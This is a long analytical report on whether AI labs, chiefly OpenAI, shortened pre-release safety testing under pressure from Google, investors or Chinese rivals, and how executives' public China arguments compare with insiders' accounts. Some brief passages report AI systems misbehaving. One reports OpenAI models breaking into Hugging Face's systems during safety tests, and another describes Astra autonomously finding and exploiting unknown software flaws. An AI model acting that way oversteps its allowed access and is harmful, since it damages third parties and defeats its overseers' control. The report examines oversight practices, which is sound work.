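The comparison may exaggerate the cut in testing time. Six months is roughly the whole period between the end of GPT-4's training and its launch, while "days" may refer only to the final round of tests on o3. OpenAI said that it had automated much of its testing, so a week of testing in 2025 could have covered more than a week did in 2023. But automation mostly speeds up tests that someone has already designed, and it may help less with a danger that testers notice only after weeks of working with a model.

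The sources also said that the tests had become less thorough. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises two of their complaints:

- OpenAI had promised to test for misuse by fine-tuning its models, which means training them further on specialised material, to see whether they could then help create a biological weapon. It had done this only with older and less capable models. Its safety report on o3-mini, a smaller model, gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer ones.
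- OpenAI sometimes tested "checkpoints", intermediate versions of a model that it went on developing. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI said that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released.

Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said that no common standard required fine-tuning tests, and that it followed best practice and published its methods.

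METR, one of the outside groups that tested o3, publicly confirmed part of the story. TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time* reports that METR wrote that it had "relatively little time" with the model, and less than it had with o1. METR depends on OpenAI for access to unreleased models, so it had little reason to exaggerate. Its statement also suggests that its testing time shrank within a few months, which the comparison with GPT-4 alone could not show.

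Accounts of the FT report differ on which competitors prompted the rush, and some include a Chinese company. The Decoder reports that, according to the sources, OpenAI wanted to keep pace with competitors such as Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. City AM and Outsource Accelerator name the same three companies, all American.

Other summaries mention DeepSeek. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, published by Investing.com, refers to "heightened competition from new Chinese entrants such as DeepSeek". It attributes the statements about testing time to the FT, but not the statement about DeepSeek. TechBriefly says, without naming a source, that OpenAI was responding particularly to open-weight models from companies like DeepSeek. The Digital Speaker's *OpenAI’s Safety Gamble* lists DeepSeek with the three American companies.

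The FT's sources therefore probably named Meta, Google and xAI, and other writers probably added DeepSeek. Three outlets are unlikely to have picked the same three names by chance, or to have all left out DeepSeek, which had dominated AI news since January. None of the articles that mention DeepSeek attributes the explanation to an insider. Those writers could still have been right, since OpenAI had brought some launches forward after R1, but their articles are not evidence of what the testers said.

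Fundraising was a less obvious motive than it had been for o1, because OpenAI had announced at the start of April that it had raised $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the FT that no law made companies inform the public about what their models could do, "and they're all in a rush."

### GPT-5.2, December 2025

Pressure from Google was most public before GPT-5.2's release. In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3, which topped several AI model rankings. On 1 December Altman declared a code red in a memo to employees. He postponed work on advertising and AI agents so that more people could improve ChatGPT, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert*.

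Four days later the Verge reported that OpenAI had moved up the release of GPT-5.2 from later in December to the 9th. Hall's *Next ChatGPT upgrade imminent following ‘code red’ declaration* quotes the passage, in which the Verge's sources call the model OpenAI's "first response to Gemini 3". OpenAI released the model on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini* summarises a Wall Street Journal report on the financial worry behind the memo. Altman seemed to fear that if ChatGPT fell out of favour, OpenAI might not earn enough to pay for the $1.4 trillion of deals it had signed. Google could therefore threaten OpenAI's ability to meet its commitments as well as its reputation.

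Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive for applications, rejected this explanation. She told reporters that the code red had helped with the release, "but that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular", according to Fortune. She said OpenAI had been building the model for many months. The company also told reporters that some business customers had been trying it for several weeks, so the model must have existed before Altman's memo. In Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025), Simo denied that the release was rushed and said GPT-5.2 was safer than its predecessors on nearly every measure, including how it responded to users at risk of self-harm.

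Simo's evidence shows that OpenAI did not build the model in answer to Gemini 3. It does not explain the launch date, because a company can spend months on a model and still release it two weeks early to answer a competitor. The Verge's sources and Simo directly disagree only about whether OpenAI moved up the launch for that reason. The code red may also have been less dramatic than it sounded. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company had declared them before to concentrate staff on a single goal.

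None of these reports says how long the safety team had, or that anyone shortened its tests. The earlier launch date may have left testers less time, or it may have removed days when a finished model would have waited for its announcement. The business customers were checking how well the model did their work, which doesn't replace testing for dangerous abilities. The GPT-5.2 launch is therefore evidence that a domestic rival can affect a launch date, but not that this rivalry cut safety testing short.

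At the same time, OpenAI did postpone the "adult mode" it had promised for ChatGPT, from December 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. Simo said the company was still working on how to identify teenagers without mistaking adults for them.

### Testers' complaints in 2026

By July 2026, outside testers were describing problems that went beyond one launch or company. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some said they had far less time to study models before release, sometimes days instead of weeks.

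Testers often could not make full use of those days because they shared a single, capped connection to a model with other groups. They quickly used up their allowance and could not run large tests in the time they had. An extra week of access under the same limits might have added little.

Money was short as well. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models must find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, his team would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid.

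Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said testers get short deadlines and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said. A tester who demands more time, or criticises a launch too loudly, may not get access to the next model. Chan was explaining why testers cannot insist on better terms, not why companies are in a hurry. Axios wrote that American companies were racing to bring models to market, but the testers it quoted did not blame a particular rival or China.

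Some evaluators doubt that delaying launches is the right remedy. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing them for safety. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing group Apollo Research, argued that a capable model with harmful aims could do damage during training or internal tests, before any customer used it. He and others want outside testing to begin during training. If companies gave testers early access, they would also depend less on the crowded final days before a launch.

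### Sworn testimony and a lawsuit

Most of the earlier accounts were anonymous. In 2026, two former insiders made accusations under their own names in court cases, but neither said how long testers had before any particular launch.

In May, the court played recorded testimony from Murati in Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. She said Altman had once told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviews models before release. Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

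If Murati is right, OpenAI's chief executive misled a senior colleague about whether a safety review was necessary. That is more serious than a short testing period, but the published account of her testimony gives no reason why he might have wanted to avoid the review, and it doesn't mention Google, investors or China.

Murati spoke under oath and had worked closely with Altman, which makes her a stronger witness than an unnamed employee. She also had her own interests, because she had left to found a competing AI company. Khaleej Times reports that she accused Altman of "creating chaos" but also said she had wanted him to remain chief executive when the board briefly removed him in 2023. The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit, but the case was about OpenAI's mission, and jurors did not have to decide whether Altman had misled her about the review.

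In the other case, Devin Kim, an early engineer at xAI, sued the company in June 2026, claiming that it had fired him the previous September for raising safety concerns. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim said that Musk had expected proper safety testing, but that Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, had ignored Musk's instructions and rejected safeguards for the company's chatbot, Grok. Kim said that Ba fired him just before he was due to present to company leaders on safety.

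Kim's suit is valuable because it concerns xAI rather than OpenAI. It also describes a manager who resisted safety work, while the OpenAI accounts mostly describe a deadline. The reported claims do not mention a competitor. They are one side's allegations, and xAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

### Releases that OpenAI delayed in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI also paused parts of its work on a model called Astra because test results led it to fear the model might be unusually good at cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically over that concern.

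On 1 September OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that, after further evaluations, it had concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step. Later that month OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026).

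Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member and, according to Fortune (2026), a witness in the Musk trial, welcomed the Astra pause. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that the aim should be to give labs enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, voluntarily or because they must, rather than to impose a fixed delay. Another person Axios interviewed said market pressure would help determine how long such efforts lasted.

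Commercial pressure is therefore not always decisive at OpenAI. However, the company paused after it had found signs of an exceptional danger, whereas the GPT-4o and o3 testers complained that they did not have enough time to find out whether there was a danger.

### How representative the accounts are

All four detailed cases come from OpenAI, and only the GPT-4o and o3 cases include a figure for testing time. These sources gave no comparable details about other important models OpenAI released in the same period, including GPT-5 in August 2025.

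OpenAI may look like the most hurried lab in insiders' accounts because unusually many of its people have had reasons to talk. Kahn and colleagues report that nearly half of OpenAI's safety researchers resigned within about six months in 2024, after a public struggle over the company's leadership. A lab with fewer departures could rush its tests just as much without outsiders hearing of it.

Nearly all the sources for the four launches understandably stayed anonymous, because they feared retaliation or breaking the confidentiality terms in their contracts. As a result, readers cannot tell how many separate witnesses there were. For example, the same person may have spoken to both the Post and Fortune about GPT-4o. Coverage of o3 can also give a false impression of wide agreement, since many articles repeated a single FT report.

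Many of the people who complained worked on safety. They can reliably say how many days they had and which tests they dropped, but they are often less able to say why the launch date was fixed, because senior managers may have settled it in meetings they did not attend. A safety researcher may also judge a test reckless when a product manager considers it adequate. The executives who replied had the opposite bias, because they were defending their products and the company's reputation.

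People who had enough time to test have little reason to call a reporter, so the accounts can show that rushed testing happened, but not how often. They are also better evidence of the immediate cause of a launch date, such as a rival's conference, than of the background causes of a company's general pace.

### Stated causes by launch

Nobody in these accounts is reported to have blamed Chinese competition for a particular rushed test. The table gives the cause each source named and the company's response.

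| Launch | Time for testing | Stated cause | Who said so | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One week | A launch date that leaders had set | Three anonymous people, in the Sun Journal | The time was squeezed but sufficient |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Nine days | Google's I/O conference the next day | Anonymous sources, in Kahn and colleagues | Only safety and readiness set the date |
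| o1, September 2024 | Not stated | Altman's wish to impress investors | One anonymous source, in Kahn and colleagues | Evaluations were rigorous |
| o3, April 2025 | Days, for some testers less than a week | Competition, probably with Meta, Google and xAI | FT sources, as retold by The Decoder | Speed and thoroughness were in balance |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Not stated | Google's Gemini 3, as the reason for an earlier date | The Verge's anonymous sources, as retold by TMTPost | The code red did not determine the week |

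## Release decisions in which Chinese competition played a part

Besides American rivals, investors and launch dates, executives and employees have attributed some release decisions to Chinese models, beginning with DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. Chinese competition can change what a company builds, when it launches or how thoroughly it tests, and one of these can change without the others. For example, a company may copy a Chinese design without moving its launch date, or launch early without cutting any tests, as OpenAI may have done with GPT-5.2. The complaints about rushed launches concern testing, so evidence that competition changed a model's design or launch date supports them only if the company also tested less.

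### DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini

DeepSeek, a startup backed by a Chinese hedge fund, released R1 on 20 January 2025. Like OpenAI's o1, R1 works through problems in steps, and it did about as well in mathematics, coding and science. It was much cheaper to run, and anyone could download its weights. Its success set off a broad fall in AI stocks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025).

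A week after R1's release, Altman wrote on X that the model was impressive for its price and that it was "invigorating to have a new competitor", The Hill reported. He added, "we will pull up some releases", but did not say which ones or how much earlier they would be.

OpenAI released o3-mini, a small and relatively cheap reasoning model, on 31 January. SiliconANGLE cited a Wired report that OpenAI had brought the date forward in response to R1. But OpenAI had not built the model as an answer to DeepSeek. Its launch post said it had previewed o3-mini in December (OpenAI, 2025), and Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3-mini reasoning model arrives to counter DeepSeek* makes the same point to argue against treating the release date as a reaction.

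On 17 January, before R1 appeared, Altman had also written on X that OpenAI had finalised a version of o3-mini and planned to release it in about two weeks. It launched exactly two weeks later. Wired's report could still be right if OpenAI had privately settled on a day in early February, in which case R1 brought the launch forward by days.

In the same post, Altman thanked the outside safety researchers who had tested o3-mini, so at least some of the outside testing came before R1. In the system card, published on launch day, OpenAI (2025) rated the model's risk as low for cyberattacks and medium for persuasion, autonomy, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Medium was the highest rating at which OpenAI would release a model, so a test that understated any of those three risks could have led OpenAI to release a model that its policy barred.

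Neither The Hill nor SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI cut the tests in response to DeepSeek. The Financial Times' sources on o3 complained that the o3-mini safety report lacked fine-tuning results, but the published summaries do not connect this complaint with R1.

### Meta and Llama 4

R1 affected the design of a model at Meta, which was then preparing Llama 4, the next generation of its open-weight models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Meta is reportedly scrambling ‘war rooms’ of engineers*, relays a report by The Information that Meta had set up four teams to study how DeepSeek had done so well. Two worked on how to copy DeepSeek's cheap training and operation, according to The Decoder. Another studied DeepSeek's training data, and the last considered how to restructure Meta's models. Executives worried that the next Llama would not match DeepSeek. Jon Carvill, a Meta spokesman, played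 down these concerns.

*Meta's 'MoE' Mistake*, by Siegler, quotes a later CNBC report on how Meta chose Llama 4's design. Earlier Llama models were dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every piece of text. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides much of the network into parts and uses only a few at a time, so a very large model can run with fairly little computation. Some of Meta's staff wanted Llama 4 to stay dense, partly because Meta had planned to build better voice recognition on that design. According to CNBC, Meta chose a mixture of experts "due in part to DeepSeek's innovations and the promise of pulling ahead of OpenAI".

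According to CNBC's sources, both a Chinese and an American company influenced the decision. DeepSeek had shown Meta a better method, which Meta hoped to use to overtake rivals including OpenAI.

The evidence on timing is weaker. Meta released the first two Llama 4 models over a weekend in April 2025, although many people had expected them at LlamaCon, its developer conference later that month. *Llama 4 is a technical triumph and a strategic stumble* calls the timing odd. It also quotes Meta's vice president of generative AI, who explained outside companies' trouble running the models by saying that Meta "dropped the models as soon as they were ready". His remark suggests that Meta was in a hurry, but he did not say which competitor it was responding to.

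Meta postponed the launch of its largest model, Behemoth, to June and then to the autumn or later because engineers were struggling to improve it enough, according to *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025). Strong competition can delay a launch as well as speed it up, since a company gains little by releasing a flagship model that compares badly with those already available.

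A late design change could have reduced the time for Llama 4's safety testing, because a team that rebuilds a model and keeps its launch date has less time for the remaining work. None of the people quoted in these accounts said this happened. They complained about Llama 4's performance and Meta's strategy.

R1 also made some people at Meta doubt that the company should give its models away. They were upset that DeepSeek had used pieces of Llama's architecture, according to a CNBC report republished by Newsio (2025), and by December 2025 Meta was developing a model whose weights it might not release. CNBC's sources considered Llama 4's failure a significant reason for the change.

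### OpenAI's open-weight models

DeepSeek's R1 pushed OpenAI towards open weights, though it had the opposite effect on Meta. On the day OpenAI released o3-mini, a Reddit user asked Altman if the company would consider publishing model weights. He answered that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different strategy. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) linked the remark to the DeepSeek shock. In the full answer, which Willison reproduced, Altman also said that not everyone at OpenAI agreed with him and that the matter was not the company's highest priority.

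On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Altman said that without such a release the world "was gonna head to be mostly built on Chinese open source models", according to NDTV, which cited a CNBC report. He said this was not the only factor, but that it "loomed large".

His statement is strong evidence that Chinese competition affected what OpenAI offered, because he was explaining a decision he had helped make. It also suited OpenAI's case in Washington, where the company had been asking for support as the democratic alternative to Chinese AI. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, points out that OpenAI kept its most valuable intellectual property secret. The open model, which Chinese competition had influenced, belonged to a secondary product line. Two days after releasing it,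 OpenAI released its flagship, GPT-5, without the weights.

OpenAI released these models later than planned. Altman had announced an open-weight release in March, and in July OpenAI postponed it indefinitely over security concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. A company cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, so OpenAI had good reason to check more carefully than it would for a model on its own servers. OpenAI delayed the release for safety even though it was openly worried about Chinese competition, which is evidence that such competition does not necessarily shorten safety testing, though the delay does not show how good the final tests were.

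### American open-weight models in 2026

In 2026, American companies cited Chinese models more openly when they launched their own. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights on 27 July. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one set of coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that some American companies were "scrambling to fight back".

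Its example was Murati's new company, Thinking Machines, which released an open-weight model that same week. But O'Brien (2026) reported in *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own DeepSeek moment* that Kimi K3 took the American industry by surprise. Thinking Machines therefore probably did not build its model in response to K3, though it may well have been responding to earlier Chinese models.

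Three American launches that autumn fit the pattern better.

**Reflection's Beam.** Reflection, a New York startup, presented its first model, Beam, on 5 October. The company bills itself as America's answer to open-source Chinese AI (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs*). In Reflection's own tests, Beam scored about the same as GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai had released in July and replaced in August (*Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*, 2026). Chinese competition thus explains much of why Reflection built Beam, but Olson (2026), in *A powerful new model from startup Reflection*, describes the model as a challenge to the American AI giants as well.

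**Meta's Muse Spark Open.** Meta returned to open weights on 15 October with a model that it said rivalled, and in some cases beat, those of leading Chinese developers, according to The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026). Western rivals seem to have mattered more to the timing. Lambert's *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026) notes that Reflection and the French company Mistral had announced their models' scores, but Meta released the weights of a stronger model before either could release theirs. Reflection released the weights of its model, Beam, the next day, according to FutureSearch. Lambert adds that all of these models were competing with Chinese ones released months earlier.

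*Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) reports that Meta said it had given the model extra safety training and that the model met the thresholds of the company's internal risk framework. This is Meta's own account, and it doesn't show how long the tests took, but it doesn't support the idea that Meta skipped them to catch up with China.

Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. In *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*, Fried (2026) reports that Matt Wood, the chief AI and technology officer of Amazon's cloud business, said there was a gap for a capable open-weight model from "a trusted, U.S. based organization". Fried explains that many of the leading open-weight models came from China. Chinese competition was therefore part of Wood's stated reason for building the model, though Amazon (2026) also stressed speed, cost and customers' wish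 to run and adapt models themselves.

Amazon probably timed the launch of Ergo to coincide with re:Invent, its annual cloud conference, where it presented the model. Wood said that Amazon had begun building the "production line" behind the model about 11 months earlier, half a year before Kimi K3 appeared. Google's conference had put pressure on the testers of GPT-4o, and a company's own conference can do the same, but neither Wood nor Fried says that Amazon shortened any tests.

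In these cases, Chinese competition helps explain why American companies built or opened certain models. R1 is the only case in which the head of a frontier lab said a Chinese model had changed his launch dates, and the one launch that reporters linked to his statement was already due at about that time. No named source or insider in these accounts says that a company tested a model less because of a Chinese rival.

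### Why Chinese open-weight models belong to both races

Chinese open-weight models compete for American customers as well as for national advantage. Suppose an American bank stops paying Anthropic and instead runs Kimi K3, made by the Chinese lab Moonshot, on rented servers in Virginia. Anthropic loses the same revenue as if the bank had switched to Google, even if Moonshot earns nothing. A manager who then rushes out a cheaper model to win the bank back is responding to both Chinese competition and ordinary commercial pressure.

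Publishing K3's weights lets other businesses host the model, so Moonshot, a Chinese company, does not need enough computing power to serve every user itself. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* suggests that K3 could therefore spread far beyond Moonshot's own infrastructure and compete with closed American systems. Hosts that offer the same model must also compete on price, while a closed lab decides what to charge for its own.

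The savings from using Chinese models vary widely. Axios reported in July that K3 cost 40% less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and placed above it in a broad ranking of text models. Axios also said some Chinese models cost up to 50 times less than their competitors. A business that needs the strongest model may therefore save much less than one with simple, repetitive work. American companies can also compete on price. Amazon reported that the average task in its own coding test cost $1.41 with Ergo and $1.58 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, K3's successor.

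This commercial threat gives American labs another reason to warn about Chinese models. After K3's release, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", according to Scientific American. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* notes that Ball personally supports open models, but that many people who shape the discussion have an incentive to make the best ones look less capable. A commentator quoted in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) argued that the labs' chief executives would hardly lobby against open-weight models unless they saw them as serious competition.

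Companies that profit from open models have the opposite interest. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to the businesses that run them. Its *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter, argues that open weights let many more researchers find flaws and develop safeguards. This outside scrutiny could be valuable, but most of it would happen after release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

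Some Western companies and governments cannot use Chinese models or do not want to, and Reflection hopes to sell to these customers. In May 2026, it agreed to supply models to the US Departments of Energy and War. For contracts like these, an American lab competes mostly with other American labs, even when the customer buys American because of China.

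## Whether the public and inside explanations conflict

Executives cite China when they ask governments for light regulation, while insiders who describe hurried tests mostly cite Google, investors or a launch date. Both explanations can be true, since a company can have several reasons for what it does.

### What counts as a conflict

Two explanations conflict only if they meet four conditions:

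- They concern the same decision, such as the date of a particular launch.
- They explain it at the same level. "Why did the lab launch on Monday and not a week later?" is a different question from "Why does the lab work so fast?"
- Both speakers are in a position to know the reason.
- The explanations cannot both be true.

The public and inside explanations of GPT-4o's release date probably conflict, though not about China. Fortune's sources said OpenAI chose 13 May because of Google's conference. OpenAI said that only its safety and readiness processes determined its release dates, which would rule out the conference as a reason. If the sources knew how OpenAI chose the date, one of these accounts is wrong.

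Altman told senators that American companies should not slow down, which is a claim about general pace and policy. A tester who complains about one week in May 2024 is talking about a different, more specific decision. A similar conflict would exist over China if an executive had told Congress that OpenAI launched on 13 May to answer a Chinese model, but Altman said nothing like that.

"We must stay ahead of China" and "we launched on 13 May because of Google" can therefore both be true. If Google had held its conference a week later, OpenAI might well have launched a week later too, which would make Google the immediate cause of the date. China would be a background cause if, without a Chinese AI industry, American labs might have raised less money, won less political support and felt less urgency, and GPT-4o might have arrived months later.

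Even if the public and inside explanations are compatible, both may be false. Competition with Google, Anthropic and Meta might have made OpenAI work just as fast even if no Chinese lab had ever trained a model. In that case, an executive who blamed China for the hurry would be misleading people, perhaps without realising it. Comparing what executives and testers say cannot rule this out, because neither group describes what would have happened without Chinese competition.

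### Four readings of the gap

If the explanations do not contradict each other, their difference must have another cause. Four readings are plausible, and each implies different private statements and company behavior.

**Executives are insincere.** On this reading, they don't much fear China, or don't believe the rules they oppose would help it, and they bring up China because the argument works. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America on an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." If so, executives should rarely describe China as a danger in private papers, and their companies should neglect expensive precautions against it. They should also warn about China more when a bill threatens them and less when they want something from Beijing.

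Mark Zuckerberg's record fits that last prediction. According to Transformer, he jogged around Tiananmen Square in 2016 as a publicity stunt while courting the Chinese government. In 2018, he told senators that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. He could have changed his mind, but he was under pressure over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal when he gave the warning.

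**Executives choose true reasons that suit the audience.** A company may want to beat Google, please its investors and keep America ahead of China at once. Its chief executive can then truthfully talk to senators about China and to investors about market share. If this reading is right, the same person's reasons should vary by audience. China should also come up in private, though less often than in testimony, and companies with different goals should use similar language when they write to the same office.

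The last of these predictions holds. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all presented their 2025 submissions to the White House as part of an international contest, although they wanted different policies. An Axios report quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) said that senior officials under President Biden were "unusually blunt in private" that they wanted above all to stop China from winning. Executives who mentioned China were not necessarily inventing a fear, since officials were often already worried about it.

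**The domestic race is part of the national one.** Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, also distinguishes the race among companies from the race between superpowers. If America competes with China through its companies, a lab that tries to beat Google also advances American AI. Executives and staff would then talk freely about both American and Chinese rivals, and the labs would speed up when Chinese models improve, as Altman promised after R1. They would also be fairly content if another American lab led, because the country would still be ahead.

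**Reporting over-represents one kind of source.** Journalists who cover rushed tests mostly hear from safety staff and outside testers, who seldom help set company strategy. Reporters writing about a launch also ask about that launch, not about why the whole industry is in a hurry. If this reading is right, insiders in other jobs, such as security or government relations, should talk about China more often, and a company's full internal records should mention China more than the press coverage does.

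These readings can all be true. Altman might choose his reasons to suit his audience, another executive might exaggerate a threat he doesn't believe in, and newspapers might hear from too few strategists.

### A worked example with invented probabilities

An insider who names Google only slightly weakens the claim that China matters. The example below illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that concern about China is a real background cause of a lab's pace. Then an employee tells a newspaper that the lab chose a launch date because of Google. If China is a background cause, there might be an 80% chance of hearing this, since the employee is explaining a date and Google still competes with the lab every week. If China plays no part, the chance might be 90%. By Bayes' rule, the new probability that China is a real background cause is:

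(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.47

The employee's statement has lowered the probability from 50% to 47%. It barely helps because you would expect to hear it either way.

Private documents can be much stronger evidence. Suppose a court releases several years of a lab's internal planning papers. The chance that they never mention China might be only 15% if China is a background cause, compared with 60% if it plays no part. Every row of the table starts from 50%.

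| What you learn | Chance of this if China is a background cause | Chance of this if it is not | New probability that it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| One insider attributes a launch date to Google | 80% | 90% | 47% |
| Five insiders do so independently | 33% | 59% | 36% |
| Planning papers never mention China | 15% | 60% | 20% |
| Planning papers do mention China | 85% | 40% | 68% |

Five insiders count for more than one, but only if they speak independently.

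The result also depends on how likely insiders are to mention background causes. If employees who believed that China drove the company would usually say so, the chance of hearing only about Google might be 40% instead of 80%. One statement that mentions only Google would then lower the probability to 31%. An argument based on the insiders' silence about China therefore needs a reason to expect that they would have mentioned it.

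The same statement is strong evidence about the immediate cause. Suppose an insider would name Google 10% of the time if China determined the launch date, and 80% of the time if it didn't. Hearing an insider name Google would then lower the probability that China determined the date from 50% to 11%. The accounts of rushed tests can therefore be strong evidence against the idea that China fixed a particular date, but only weak evidence against the idea that it affects the industry's general pace.

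Private documents deserve more weight when they were not written to impress or persuade anyone. A board paper comparing launch dates is therefore better evidence than a pitch to investors or an email to a wealthy donor.

### What founders and executives said in private

In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman emailed Elon Musk to propose a Manhattan Project for AI. Andrew Marantz, who investigated Altman for the New Yorker with Ronan Farrow, described the email in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*. According to Marantz, the enemy in place of the Nazis was "either China in a national security context, or Google in a competitive" corporate one.

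When Altman pitched OpenAI to Musk and the researchers he wanted to hire, he presented Google as the enemy and promised a nonprofit that would put safety first, unlike Google, a huge for-profit business. *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'* (Hetzner, 2024) also describes OpenAI's founding as a response to Google. Altman's stated reason for starting the company was thus closer to insiders' later accounts of GPT-4o than to what he told Congress.

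His later worries about China could still have been real. According to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race to China began in 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. A pitch from 2015 would probably have focused on Google whether or not its author later came to fear China. But the pitch shows that the founders wanted to compete with Google before they had a Chinese rival to cite. It also counts against the idea that the domestic race was always just part of the national one, since a founder who cared mainly about America's lead would have had little reason to object to Google holding it.

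Evidence from 2017 is more damaging. Transformer reports that Altman told intelligence officials about a supposed Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for government money. One of the officials concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". The judgement is useful because the official heard the claim directly and had no competing company to promote. But it is still an opinion about Altman's motives, and he might have been repeating a rumour he believed.

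Farrow's more general explanation is that Altman often works out what the other person wants and says he wants it too. Farrow told WNYC Studios this after more than a hundred interviews with people close to Altman and many conversations with Altman himself. For instance, national security officials from the Biden administration told the reporters that Altman had urged them to regulate AI more heavily, but on the first full day of Trump's second term, Altman joined the new administration's push to build data centres quickly.

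Farrow's account suggests that Altman chooses his reasons to suit his audience, although some former colleagues Farrow interviewed would call it lying. Altman has reasonably said that his views changed with circumstances, and he described himself to Farrow as a people pleaser. Farrow also found that rivals were spreading false stories about Altman's private life, so criticism from competitors warrants some caution. None of this is evidence about executives at other companies.

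Anthropic's private and public statements rest on the same idea. According to Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic told investors in a pitch deck that companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". In a public essay about DeepSeek and export controls, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that a temporary lead could become "a durable advantage". Amadori and colleagues explain the theory behind both statements, which is that once AI can do most AI research, whoever has the best system improves it fastest, so even a small lead keeps growing.

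The theory applies equally to companies and countries. An executive who believes the theory has reason to fear both Google and China, and can honestly describe either fear. The pitch deck passage is about companies, presumably because investors profit only if Anthropic stays ahead, while the essay on export controls is about countries. Together, the two documents are better evidence than anything from OpenAI that one race is part of the other.

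The theory also gives executives a reason to hurry regardless of who is in second place. If a few months' lead could become permanent, even a small delay for testing looks dangerous.

### Guarding models against theft

A Chinese agency that stole a frontier model's weights would gain in a day what might otherwise take Chinese labs months of work. Executives who fear that China will catch up should therefore want to prevent theft even more than they want to avoid regulation. Good security is expensive, restricts which employees can use a model, and slows their research, so a company that adopts it gives better evidence that it fears China catching up than one that only warns Congress.

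Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on keeping future AI systems under human control. In June 2024 he said he had written an internal memo calling the company's protection against foreign actors stealing model weights and key research secrets "egregiously insufficient". He said he shared it with colleagues and a few leaders, who mostly told him it was helpful. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises his account.

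A few weeks later, he said, OpenAI had a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The board apparently questioned the company's leaders about security, and the leaders were unhappy with him. The human resources department gave him a formal warning. Futurism's *Puppet Masters* adds that, by his account, the department called his warning about the Chinese Communist Party "racist" and unconstructive.

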